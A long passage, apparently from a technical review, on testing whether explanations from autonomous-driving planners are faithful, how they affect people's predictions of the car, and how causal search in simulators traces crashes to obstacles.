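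The researchers then looked for what did determine the path. In a version of the model with further training, they mirrored the recorded motion history, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The planned path switched sides too, but in every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction, which matched the images. The path therefore followed the motion history rather than the stated reason.

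The attention weights, by contrast, might suggest that the reasoning mattered. When this version produced its path, 19% of the attention in its final layer went to its reasoning.

However, the benchmark may exaggerate the problem. If a planner without cameras can score 92.9, continuing the current motion must be good enough in most of the benchmark's scenes. A model's reasons have little chance to affect the path in those scenes, so the test may miss an influence they have in harder situations.

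### Reasons written with hindsight

A model that writes training explanations for recorded drives often has access to what the driver did next. It can therefore work backwards from the manoeuvre to a reason, whereas the driving model has to choose a manoeuvre based on the scene.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how including the car's recorded future path in the prompt affects a labelling model's explanations. The model explained 100 difficult scenes involving hard braking, stopping or sharp turns. It explained each scene twice, with the same 12 images, instructions and settings. The only difference was that one prompt included ten points from the recorded path.

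Two people scored all 200 explanations without seeing the future path or knowing which version they were reading. They gave each explanation 0 to 2 points for grounding in the scene, absence of invented facts, specificity and causal coherence. The explanations written with hindsight scored lower on all four, and 50% of them contained a severe invention, compared with 29% of those written without it. In one case, the model justified a turn with a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist.

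The raters also compared the two explanations of each scene side by side. They preferred the one without hindsight in 121 of 200 judgements and the one with hindsight in 48, with 31 ties. The judgements are not independent, because both raters judged the same scenes. But even if the raters had always agreed, the split would be about 60 scenes to 24, which has only about a 1 in 10,000 probability of happening by chance.

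This is good evidence that hindsight makes a labelling model invent reasons. But Huang and colleagues' "causal faithfulness" is a human rating of the text, and the study didn't involve a planner's decisions. An explanation can get the top score and still have no influence on the car that later learns from it. The scores also don't measure whether the explanation fits what the driver did, although developers provide the future path to achieve that fit.

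The result matters for NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, because the models that wrote most of its labels also received the car's path. The two-stage procedure for human annotators partly protects their labels.

### Changing the real road

Researchers can also remove or move a real object on the road, keep the car, software and route the same, and check whether the car's behaviour changes. The images are real, but it is harder to change only one thing.

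When the driver at the pick-up zone steered away from the parked cars, this changed both the test car's distance from them and its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead of the test car would have distinguished between the two explanations. Removing the traffic cone in the other incident was a cleaner test, although it ruled out only the cone and did not show what had raised the reading.

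A road test also measures the whole car, including the backup brake. If the team had removed the cyclist from the cyclist tests, the car would presumably have driven on, and an engineer could have wrongly concluded that the planner, rather than the backup brake, was responding to cyclists. To avoid this mistake, engineers need to record which component triggered the stop, or replay the scene through the planner alone.

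Road tests are expensive, but a clear effect takes few runs to establish. Suppose a car stops in all three runs with an object present and in none of three without it. If the team ran the tests in random order and the object had no effect, this result would have a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. With five runs of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 252.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a camera-based planner responds to the regions that an explanation labels "pedestrian". The engineer picks eight scenes from separate drives, covers the labelled region in each and measures how far the path moves. The engineer then repeats this with a randomly placed mask of the same size. These numbers, in metres, are invented:

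| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled region covered | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Random region covered | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Difference | +1.5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

Comparing the masks within each scene matters because some scenes are more sensitive to any mask. The average difference is 0.73 metres.

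A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce an average difference this large. If the labelled regions mattered no more than random ones, the difference in each scene could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Eight scenes allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. Five of these give an average at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 5/256, or about 0.02.

The same method works for written reasoning, with an edited decision replacing the labelled mask and a paraphrase replacing the random mask.

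It also shows how little the SPHINX sequence can prove. One independent sequence allows only two combinations, so its p-value cannot fall below 0.5. Treating the 13 frames as independent would misleadingly allow a p-value as low as 1/8,192. Do and colleagues could have tested that sequence properly by comparing the highlighted mask with 99 sets of random masks, for example. If the highlighted mask had changed the steering more than every random set did, the p-value would have been 0.01, but the result would have applied only to that sequence.

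To plan a larger test, the engineer can estimate the number of scenes needed:

n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) × s / δ)²

Here δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real effect. For a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. If s is 0.8 metres, the engineer needs about 25 scenes to detect a difference of 0.4 metres and about 100 to detect one of 0.2 metres.

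Testing many concepts requires a stricter significance threshold. If an engineer runs independent tests on ten concepts that have no effect, each at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Kenny and colleagues used in their online study, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten concepts, the threshold becomes 0.005, so the pedestrian result, with a p-value of 0.02, is no longer significant. The number of scenes needed per concept rises from about 25 to 47.

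The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, so it suits a first search for possible causes. Suppose three other concepts have p-values of 0.004 and the remaining six are all above 0.1. The pedestrian result then has the fourth-smallest p-value, 5/256, or about 0.0195. The method compares this with 4/10 of 0.05, which is 0.02. The p-value is just below that threshold, so all four concepts pass.

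An engineer who picks one concept as the suspected cause before looking at the readings doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. But if the engineer picks it after looking through the readings for ten concepts, they have to test it on new scenes, because results from the original scenes are biased towards whichever concept stood out.

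## Testing whether explanations help people predict the car

Even a faithful explanation helps only if a person notices it, understands it and works out what it implies about the car's behaviour, so researchers have to test people as well as software.

### Designing the study

In the most direct task, participants watch a recorded drive that stops just before the car acts, then predict what it will do next. Researchers check the predictions against the rest of the recording. Counterfactual questions, such as whether the car would still stop if a traffic cone were gone, test understanding more deeply, but the recording doesn't show the answers, so researchers have to rerun the planner on an altered scene or repeat the drive.

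Many studies collect ratings instead. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 people saw an interface that gave either a lot of information or a little. They chose an action in each driving scenario, then rated their confidence, their comfort and their trust in the car. Ratings are easy to gather, but a person can trust a car more without predicting it any better. The study of 101 people in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) used trust ratings along with a quiz that had right and wrong answers.

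The control group needs a display too, because a panel of changing numbers may affect people's answers just by attracting or dividing their attention. Showing the control group the objects the car has detected would test whether reasons add anything to that information. Showing them concept readings copied from a different drive instead would test whether correct readings work better than ones that merely look convincing.

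Researchers can show every participant both displays or give each group one. The first approach needs fewer people, but participants learn as they go, so the order has to vary. With separate groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

For an 80% chance of detection, z₂ is 0.84, as in the formula for the number of scenes, but z₁ is 1.96 because the threshold of 0.05 is two-sided. Detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) then requires about 63 people per group, and a small one (d = 0.2) about 392. If the researchers make six comparisons and apply a Bonferroni correction, detecting the medium effect requires 97 per group.

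It is easy to recruit this many participants online, but not among safety drivers, the people most likely to use such a display. Tests with members of the public can show whether an explanation is understandable, but not whether it adds anything to what a professional already knows about the car.

Before collecting data, researchers should fix the main question, the number of comparisons, the correct answers, and the rules for excluding participants and choosing clips. If they choose clips because the display was informative, they will learn how well people use a good explanation, but not how often the display provides one.

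### Motional staff and members of the public

Kenny and colleagues first tested whether other people would change their minds as the safety driver had. They recruited nine drivers, test engineers and test specialists from Motional, and 30 US citizens from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Everyone watched recordings of the three surprising track incidents, involving the pick-up zone, the cone and the cyclist.

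Participants first saw each clip without explanations. They rated two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what the car would do if something were different. They scored their confidence in each answer and explained their prediction in writing. They then watched the same clip with CW-Net's readings and answered again.

By the researchers' measure, beliefs about the reason improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. The researchers counted a switch from the wrong reason to the right one, more confidence in the right reason, or less confidence in the wrong one as an improvement, so some of these 35 people may not have changed their minds. With only nine experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who improve runs from 52% to nearly 100%.

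The language model GPT-5 judged the written answers. The researchers refined its instructions over three rounds on the experts' texts, then ran it only once on everyone else's, so they could not adjust the scoring to suit the larger group's results. The non-experts' first answers tended to match the safety driver's initial belief (p < 10⁻⁹). Their later answers moved towards the driver's final belief (p < 0.0002) and the true reason (p < 10⁻⁵).

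These p-values are probably too small. Even if all 30 people had agreed, a test that counted each person once would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. The researchers probably counted each person's answers to the three incidents separately, although answers from the same person are not independent.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Some people would have revised their answers just because they saw the clip and got the questions a second time. The display also hinted at the answer, since a high reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" points to one of the two reasons offered. A second group that rewatched the clips with speed figures instead of explanations would have shown how much of the change came from the explanations.

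People whose beliefs about the reason for the car's behavior improved also tended to improve their predictions. The coefficient was 9.86 ± 2.07 (p < 0.001) among non-experts and 2.02 ± 0.87 (p = 0.02) among experts. Kenny and colleagues conclude that prediction questions can stand in for direct measures of a person's mental model. That is reasonable, but the two answers are hardly separate evidence, because someone who no longer thinks the cone made the car stop will naturally predict that the car would stop without it.

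The paper describes a consistent mechanism in both groups, because the relationship between the chosen reasons and the written ones was similar (a coefficient of 0.23 for experts and 0.27 for non-experts). But the link between beliefs and predictions was only about a fifth as strong among the experts, perhaps because professionals are slower to change their confidence after one clip. The study had only nine experts, too few to tell, and their coefficient of 0.23 was not significant (p = 0.243).

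The choice of clips limits both groups' results because the researchers used three incidents in which the explanation had already changed the driver's mind. The study is fairly good evidence that other people can follow the same reasoning, but it can't show how often CW-Net would help when a car does something odd.

### Recordings from Las Vegas

The second study had a control group and used public roads. It measured situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers often measure this with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which they freeze a scene, blank the screen and ask questions.

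Of 100 people recruited through Prolific, 99 passed the attention checks. Fifty-one saw CW-Net's readings and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Each person watched clips of six surprising events and six unsurprising ones, plus one attention-check clip. After each clip, they answered six two-choice questions. Four were about perception (what the car's inputs were), one about comprehension (why the car was behaving that way) and one about projection (what it would do if something changed).

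Kenny and colleagues averaged each person's answers to each type of question and compared the groups with two-tailed t-tests. They published confidence intervals for the surprising events, and these match the standard formula for two groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

d ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))]

The same formula gives the intervals for unsurprising events in the table below.

| Questions about | Surprising events: d (95% interval) | Unsurprising events: d (95% interval) |
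|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.290 (0.857 to 1.723) | 0.085 (−0.31 to 0.48) |
| Comprehension | 0.996 (0.578 to 1.413) | −0.514 (−0.91 to −0.11) |
| Projection | 0.606 (0.203 to 1.009) | −0.142 (−0.54 to 0.25) |

All three effects for surprising events remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The projection result matters most here because it concerns prediction. If scores are roughly normally distributed, its d of 0.606 means that a random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person from the control group about 67% of the time. MIT News describes the online results as a significant improvement in people's ability to predict the car, but doesn't mention that this applied only to surprising events.

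The large perception effect is less impressive than its size suggests, because people who saw CW-Net's display may have answered some questions just by remembering the screen. That display names things the car might be responding to, while a speed and steering display does not.

The bigger problem is that, for safety reasons, a person rather than the planner drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers looked for moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track, such as braking for a vehicle that wasn't there. The real reasons for these manoeuvres were therefore the driver's own. The "correct" answers were the researchers' interpretation of the planner's reasons, and nobody let the planner drive those scenes to check what it would have done.

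The participants also answered after seeing the car act. Their projection answers show that they could apply an explanation to a variation of the event they had just watched. The researchers could have tested whether explanations build a lasting mental model by switching the display off and asking for predictions about new events.

Only six clips were surprising, two for each of three concepts. Testing more people on the same clips would narrow the confidence intervals but not show whether explanations help with other surprises.

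Kenny and colleagues report no significant differences for the unsurprising events and take this as confirmation that explanations did no harm. The comprehension result does not support that, because its interval lies entirely below zero and its uncorrected p-value is about 0.012. That p-value misses the threshold of 0.0083 that comes from correcting for all six comparisons, but it would be significant at the threshold of 0.0167 that comes from correcting for only the three comparisons on unsurprising events. Correcting for six is defensible, but the lack of a significant difference depends on that choice.

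To support a claim of no harm, researchers decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. If the limit were 0.2 standard deviations and the explanations had no effect, a study would need about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim.

Explanations could plausibly make ordinary driving harder to understand. CW-Net gives many false alarms, so a viewer who sees an explanation with a high percentage during a routine slowdown may mistake it for the cause. Since most driving is routine, even a modest loss of understanding there could matter more than a gain in rare surprises.

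### Agreement with the driver's mistake

The 2024 preprint of the CW-Net paper reports a different study, with 120 people. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car. Average agreement was 5.46 without explanations and 3.37 with them, a reported effect size of d = 1.58.

If s is the standard deviation of the ratings, then:

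d = (5.46 − 3.37) / s = 2.09 / s

A d of 1.58 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 1.32 points, which is plausible for a seven-point scale. The effect is very large by the usual conventions.

But the participants may only have been persuaded by the car's display. Someone who reads "Approaching stopped vehicle" there has a reason to stop blaming the cone, whether or not the message is right. A made-up message might have lowered agreement that the cone was the cause just as much. The researchers knew from the track test that it was not, but the participants' ratings don't show that they could tell a good explanation from a bad one.

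People can also give up a wrong belief without learning the correct one. An average of 3.37 on a seven-point scale is only slight disagreement, since the midpoint is 4, so the typical participant may have gone from fairly sure to undecided. That is an improvement for an overconfident supervisor, but an undecided person can't predict much. The published paper's counterfactual questions are a better test, even though their effect size is less than half as large.

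A study could separate persuasion from understanding by giving a third group false explanations. If that group's agreement with the driver's belief fell as much as everyone else's while its predictions got worse, the fall would measure persuasion.

### What and why, in simulators and on the road

Koo and colleagues ran a well-known driving-simulator experiment in 2015 in which the car told drivers, before it acted, what it was about to do, why, or both. According to the summary in *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), people drove most safely when they heard both but preferred to hear only the reason, so the display people like best may not be the safest. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) also cites the experiment as evidence that constant explanations can overload drivers and distract them from their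 main task.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulator. Each person experienced four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a chance to approve or reject the action. People trusted and liked the car more when it explained its action beforehand. The study found no difference in anxiety or mental workload between conditions, but with 32 people it could have missed increases smaller than about half a standard deviation.

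*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations aimed at perception, comprehension and projection. Explanations improved trust, but one of the three types also raised mental workload. A higher workload may be harmless, since a person who is thinking about what the car will do is working harder than one who has stopped paying attention. It becomes harmful when it leaves too little attention for the road, and a questionnaire about effort can't distinguish harmless workload from harmful workload.

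*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on real roads. A human driver played the part of the automated system, and passengers saw explanations overlaid on their view of the road. These showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations.

A display that showed what the car detected, but not why it acted, improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort. Some of CW-Net's benefit might therefore come from telling people what the car has noticed, which a simpler display could do without making any claim about why the car acted. The Las Vegas test can't rule this out, because its control display showed speed and steering but neither what the car had noticed nor why it acted.

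However, Kim and colleagues' passengers did not need to predict a planner's mistakes, because a human was making the decisions. A display of perceived objects might reassure people when the car drives well but mislead them when it drives badly. In the CW-Net cyclist tests, the perception system had detected the cyclist, so a perception display would have shown the cyclist and given the driver no sign that the planner was ignoring them.

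Better awareness doesn't always come with greater trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an augmented-reality display that marked different types of object raised situational awareness but left trust and mental effort unchanged. This could be a good result for a supervisor, who needs to know when to trust the car.

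The same paper describes a study of vehicle displays that brought 74 people back over three days. A study of explanations could use that design to test whether people keep reading them after the novelty wears off and whether their predictions improve with practice, neither of which can be tested in a single online session of short clips.

### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman and colleagues tested the effect of bad explanations when a car drives well. In their online experiment, 232 people watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations in speech and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine situations in three versions, with identical driving in all three. The first version explained correctly what the car was doing and why, the second gave the right action but the wrong reason, and the third gave the wrong action and the wrong reason.

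Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, keener to take control and less satisfied with the explanation. They also lowered people's ratings of how well the car drove, although the driving had not changed. These effects were stronger when the errors were larger or when the situation seemed more dangerous.

Whether the participants were too harsh depends on where an error comes from. Losing confidence in the driving is an overreaction if a separate language model wrote the wrong reason, because the mistake is then weak evidence about the planner. It is sensible if the explanation shows a false belief that the planner acts on, as in the cone incident. The participants could not tell which kind of system they were watching. The study design may also have made errors easier to spot than they would be on the road, because each person saw the same drive with both right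 and wrong explanations.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether vague explanations might spare passengers this anxiety by hiding the car's mistakes. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator for three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which concealed its errors. On the other two, it used specific terms and made errors such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had errors in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24. The errors never affected the driving. The order of the rides varied between participants, covering all six possible orders, and participants pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

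| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (seven-point scale) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (seven-point scale) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over (seven-point scale) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors clearly upset people. Anxiety was higher on the ride with 12 errors than on the vague ride (p = 0.003) or the ride with one error (p = 0.01), and button presses followed the same pattern. Vague explanations had no measurable benefit over specific ones that were nearly always right. Omeiza and colleagues go further and conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is almost perfect. Safety and anxiety ratings barely differed between the vague ride and the ride with one error, so support for this conclusion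 comes mostly from written comments. Ten people called the specific explanations plausible, while two said the same of the vague ones.

The researchers had also expected people to want control more as errors increased. The difference between the two specific rides was not significant (p = 0.61), and the researchers suggest that passengers may tolerate errors better than theory predicts. With 39 people, this is weak evidence of tolerance. The average desire for control did rise, and seven people mentioned wanting to take over after the ride with 12 errors, compared with two after the ride with one error. Eye tracking showed no significant relationship between anxiety and where people looked.

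One participant wrote that the wrong explanations made them want to keep checking the car's decisions instead of looking at the buildings. That makes the ride worse for a passenger, but checking the car's decisions is a safety driver's job. A display that lowers anxiety can therefore improve the ride for a robotaxi company's customers but make its test drivers less watchful.

The opposite danger is overtrust, or relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system anyway. They also cite conflicting results on whether explanations reduce or increase overtrust.

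These findings are compatible with the simulator results. Passengers can catch an error when the screen shows "cyclist" but they see a pedestrian. They are much less likely to catch an accurate but unfaithful explanation, because nothing they can see contradicts it.

A prediction study can measure overtrust only if some of its explanations are wrong and it reports those cases separately. Suppose people predict the car correctly in 60% of clips without a display. With one, they get 85% right when the explanation is correct and 30% when it is wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how an average can hide harm:

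| Share of explanations that are correct | Correct predictions with the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 60% |
| 55% | about 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 52% | 60% |

In the first row, the display looks like a clear success, although wrong explanations halve people's accuracy. In the last row, people would predict the car better without the display. A study that used only clips with good explanations would find 85% accuracy and miss the problem.

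## Using explanations to find faults in driving software

A person supervising a car can respond to a good explanation by slowing down or taking over, but the fault stays in the software. An engineer has to find the faulty component, change it and check that the change worked. Explanations mainly help engineers find the component, by suggesting a cause that nobody had considered.

### From odd behaviour to a tested repair

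A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Notice behaviour that the scene doesn't account for, and save the recording.
2. Read the explanation for the seconds before it happened.
3. Write down at least two possible causes, including the one that seemed obvious before reading.
4. Find a change for which these causes predict different behaviour, and change nothing else.
5. Repeat the run several times with and without the change.
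6. Repair the component responsible.
7. Test the original failure again, along with variations of it and ordinary drives that used to go well.

The third step guards against an explanation that is convincing but wrong. The fifth step matters more for cars than for most software. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same scenario can end differently on two runs because of the simulator or even the order in which the operating system schedules tasks. The last step includes ordinary drives because changing a neural network's weights to fix one error can cause another elsewhere.

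### Four surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues set only a rough plan for each day of track tests and did not stage the surprising events. They recorded what the driver said aloud before and after considering CW-Net's readings. Besides the concept percentages, the dashboard showed a map of the objects perception had detected and the path the planner had chosen.

In the first incident, the car stopped before the passenger pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The reading for "Close to another vehicle" suggested that the parked cars were the cause instead, so the driver moved the car farther from them and engaged self-driving again. The reading fell and the car drove on. The reading did not influence the planner, because the parallel variant of CW-Net was running.

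Moving the car also involved restarting self-driving, which suggests a third possible cause. In simulation, this planner was weak at pulling away from a standstill, so the car may have been stuck for reasons unrelated to the zone or the parked cars. The driver could have tested this by disengaging and re-engaging self-driving without moving the car.

In the second incident, the car stopped beside the traffic cone, and it did so again after the team had removed the cone. The reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, so the researchers suspected that the planner had matched the scene to training examples with that label, in which stopping is usually right.

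To measure how alike the runs with and without the cone were, they compared the curves for the concept reading and the car's speed. They first stretched or compressed the time axis so that matching moments lined up, then calculated the distance between the curves, which is zero if they are identical. The distance was 7.37 for the reading and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. (The 2024 preprint gives 1.12 and 1.6.)

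Comparing the stops with random events is a weak test, though, because two unrelated stops may look alike once software has aligned them in time, and both will look different from steady driving. Comparing them with stops elsewhere on the track would be more informative. The location is better evidence, since a car stopping for the cone should have driven past that spot once the cone was gone.

The main CW-Net design, in which the scorer uses the reading, appears to have been running, because the researchers mention the parallel variant only for "Close to another vehicle". To repair the fault, an engineer would still have to find out what had raised the reading. A quick first check would be to see whether the dashboard map showed a vehicle at that spot. If it did, the perception system had detected one that wasn't there; if not, the mistake arose in the planner, which is where Kenny and colleagues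 place it. Shifting the car's route slightly, or replaying the scene with parts of the map removed, could then narrow down the cause.

In the third incident, apparently also with the main design, the backup brake stopped the car for a cyclist because the planner had no input that represented cyclists. The researchers had told the driver to engage self-driving at a speed that felt safe, which also set the car's approach speed. After noticing the low reading for "Close to cyclist", the driver engaged it at lower speeds in a second round of tests (n = 23). Only a later analysis revealed the missing input.

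The obvious repair is to give the planner that input and retrain it. To find out whether the repair had worked, engineers would have to check that the planner, not the backup, ordered the braking. Another safe stop on the test track would not be enough evidence, because the car also stopped safely before the repair.

The researchers left a fourth surprising event out of their main account. They traced it to the trajectory generator, which proposes the candidate paths. CW-Net can't diagnose this kind of fault, because its readings cover only the paths it receives. If the generator never proposes a path around an obstacle, the scorer can only choose the least bad option, and the dashboard will describe that path without showing that a better one was missing.

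An engineer can tell whether the scorer or the generator failed by listing all 146 candidate paths at the moment of failure. The scorer is at fault if the list includes a good path that was not chosen, and the generator is at fault if it includes none. This check can be done without any explanation of the decision, and it should come before interpreting the concept readings.

Leaving the event out is reasonable in a study of how people use explanations, but it makes the method look more widely useful for debugging than it is. Kenny and colleagues also do not report fixing and retesting the software for any of the incidents, so their evidence covers the procedure only up to diagnosis.

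### What a low cyclist reading can prove

Kenny and colleagues argue that a badly detected concept can reveal a gap in the planner, and the cyclist incident is the best example of this. But CW-Net's F1 score for cyclists was already close to zero, so anyone who knew that score should have expected a low reading beside a real cyclist.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the reading would be low if the planner did register cyclists. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the planner cannot register them. A planner without this input would always produce a low reading. If the classifier misses only 5% of the cyclists that a planner does register, then after one low reading:

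P(no cyclist input | low reading) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If the classifier misses every cyclist, the 0.05 becomes 1 and the answer is the same 10% the engineer started with. Further runs with the same classifier don't help, because it would give a low reading every time in either case.

The low reading on the track was therefore only a reason to check the planner's configuration. The poor test score could have prompted the same check before the car approached a cyclist. A low reading would count as evidence by itself only if the classifier had already detected cyclists reliably in a planner known to receive data about them.

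The driver was right to be cautious whether the fault was in the planner or the classifier. An engineer needs to know which it was, because if the planner was at fault, retraining the classifier would leave the car just as likely to hit another cyclist.

### Which objects caused the failure

On the track, the team had to guess which object to remove. If engineers can replay the failure in a simulator, software can try many combinations. Two studies do this using actual causality, a formal theory of what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that type. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues look for the conditions that reproduce a failure. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues look for changes that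 avoid the failure.

Both studies use a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, the software removes some obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash happens. It needs no access to the network's internal numbers. The two kinds of explanation are:

- **Sufficient explanation:** a set of obstacles that causes the same crash when all the others are gone, with no smaller part of the set doing so.
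- **Necessary explanation:** a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash, with no smaller part of the set doing so.

In the earlier example, a car faces a red light and a stopped vehicle, either of which would make it stop. The light alone is a sufficient explanation, and so is the vehicle alone. The only necessary explanation is the two together, because the car stays stopped until both are gone.

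Yaacov and colleagues give a less obvious example. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce a crash into obstacle 6, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it.

The definitions depend on what counts as the same crash. If any crash counted, the software could remove the obstacle that caused the original crash and wrongly rule it out because the car then hit something farther along. Both studies therefore classify crashes by the obstacle the car hits. Elimelech and colleagues also exclude obstacles that the car had not yet observed, since these cannot have affected its steering.

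Removing the obstacles in a necessary explanation only has to prevent the original crash, so the car may still crash somewhere else. Elimelech and colleagues show a case where this happens after they remove one obstacle. By the formal definition, that obstacle would still be a necessary explanation of the first crash, so an engineer looking for a safe outcome has to check separately that the car completes the track.

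#### How the search works

Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, because each additional obstacle doubles their number. Both studies therefore estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

responsibility of an obstacle = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it)

An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash. It scores at most ½ if one other obstacle must be removed with it, as with obstacles 1 and 3, and 0 if it belongs to no necessary explanation.

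To find a necessary explanation, the software first removes random groups of obstacles, 50 times in Yaacov and colleagues' main tests, and records which removals prevent the crash. Among these successful groups, it discards any that contains a smaller successful one, then uses the rest to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. It ranks the obstacles by responsibility and removes the top one, then the top two, the top three and so on until the crash no longer happens. It then tries smaller subsets of that group in case some members were unnecessary. To find a sufficient explanation, it uses the same ranking but starts with an empty track and adds obstacles until the crash returns.

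Elimelech and colleagues tested the search for sufficient explanations on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. These are the median numbers of simulation runs, with the median explanation size in brackets. Both guided versions used 200 random samples.

| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Guided search | Guided search, then trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 205 (5) | 237 (2) |
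| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 206 (6) | 342 (2.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 207 (7) | 335 (3) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 207 (7.5) | 399 (3) |

The guided search saves work only in crowded scenes. With six obstacles, its sampling takes more work than an exhaustive search. The last step is worth the extra work because without it, the explanations are more than twice as long and include obstacles that played no part in the decision. In scenes with 15 obstacles, it reduces the median explanation from 7.5 obstacles to 3, few enough for an engineer to examine each one.

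Yaacov and colleagues tested necessary explanations on a larger scale, with 1,500 crashes in two simulators and 15 to 19 obstacles per track. They did not let the software remove the obstacle that the car had hit, since that would be a trivial answer. Across all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, the guided search needed 5% to 78% fewer runs than an exhaustive search. In one of the hardest settings, it still took 2,305 runs, compared with 3,169 for the exhaustive search.

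They describe the algorithm as certain to find an answer because a car on an empty track has nothing to hit. That argument doesn't quite cover their own experiments, which kept the struck obstacle in place, so the car might still hit it even with everything else removed.

#### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Engineers often want a passing scene as close as possible to the failing one, so they can compare what the software did in each. Yaacov and colleagues allowed 400 runs and used a third of them to find necessary explanations, then moved only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that uses passing and failing examples to learn where to search.

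In the simpler simulator, their method and random changes both always avoided the original crash, but their method moved obstacles less. On a short, narrow, winding track with 15 obstacles, the average distance between the original scene and the altered one was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random changes. In the harder simulator, their method also succeeded more often than DeCaF or random changes.

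With 16 to 19 obstacles, the 400 runs took 7 to 20 minutes on a server, about as long as random changes took. DeCaF took 8 to 28 minutes. These times are short enough for an engineer at a desk but far too long for a live display. Each run took only about one to three seconds. If a company's simulator ran a 30-second scenario in real time, 400 runs in sequence would take more than three hours.

Removing a car from traffic is a less clear test of cause than removing a fixed obstacle. If an engineer removes one car, another may reach the junction earlier and meet the test car there. Either change could explain a different outcome, so the outcome does not show that the removed car was the cause.

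The method can also only trace a decision to objects on its list. It treats the shape of the track as fixed, so if a kerb or a quirk of the map triggered the false stopped-vehicle reading in the cone incident, no set of removable objects would explain the stop. But if the car stops at the same place on an empty track, the engineer can rule out every cone, car and pedestrian and check the map and the planner instead.

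### Searching for likely failures

Both of those methods start from a failure that has already happened. Corso and Kochenderfer, in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), instead search a simulator for failures and describe them in a form people can read. Existing automated tests can produce crashes, but they often combine so many rare events that the crash would hardly ever happen on a road. They also record each test as a long list of numbers, which gives an engineer little idea of what went wrong.

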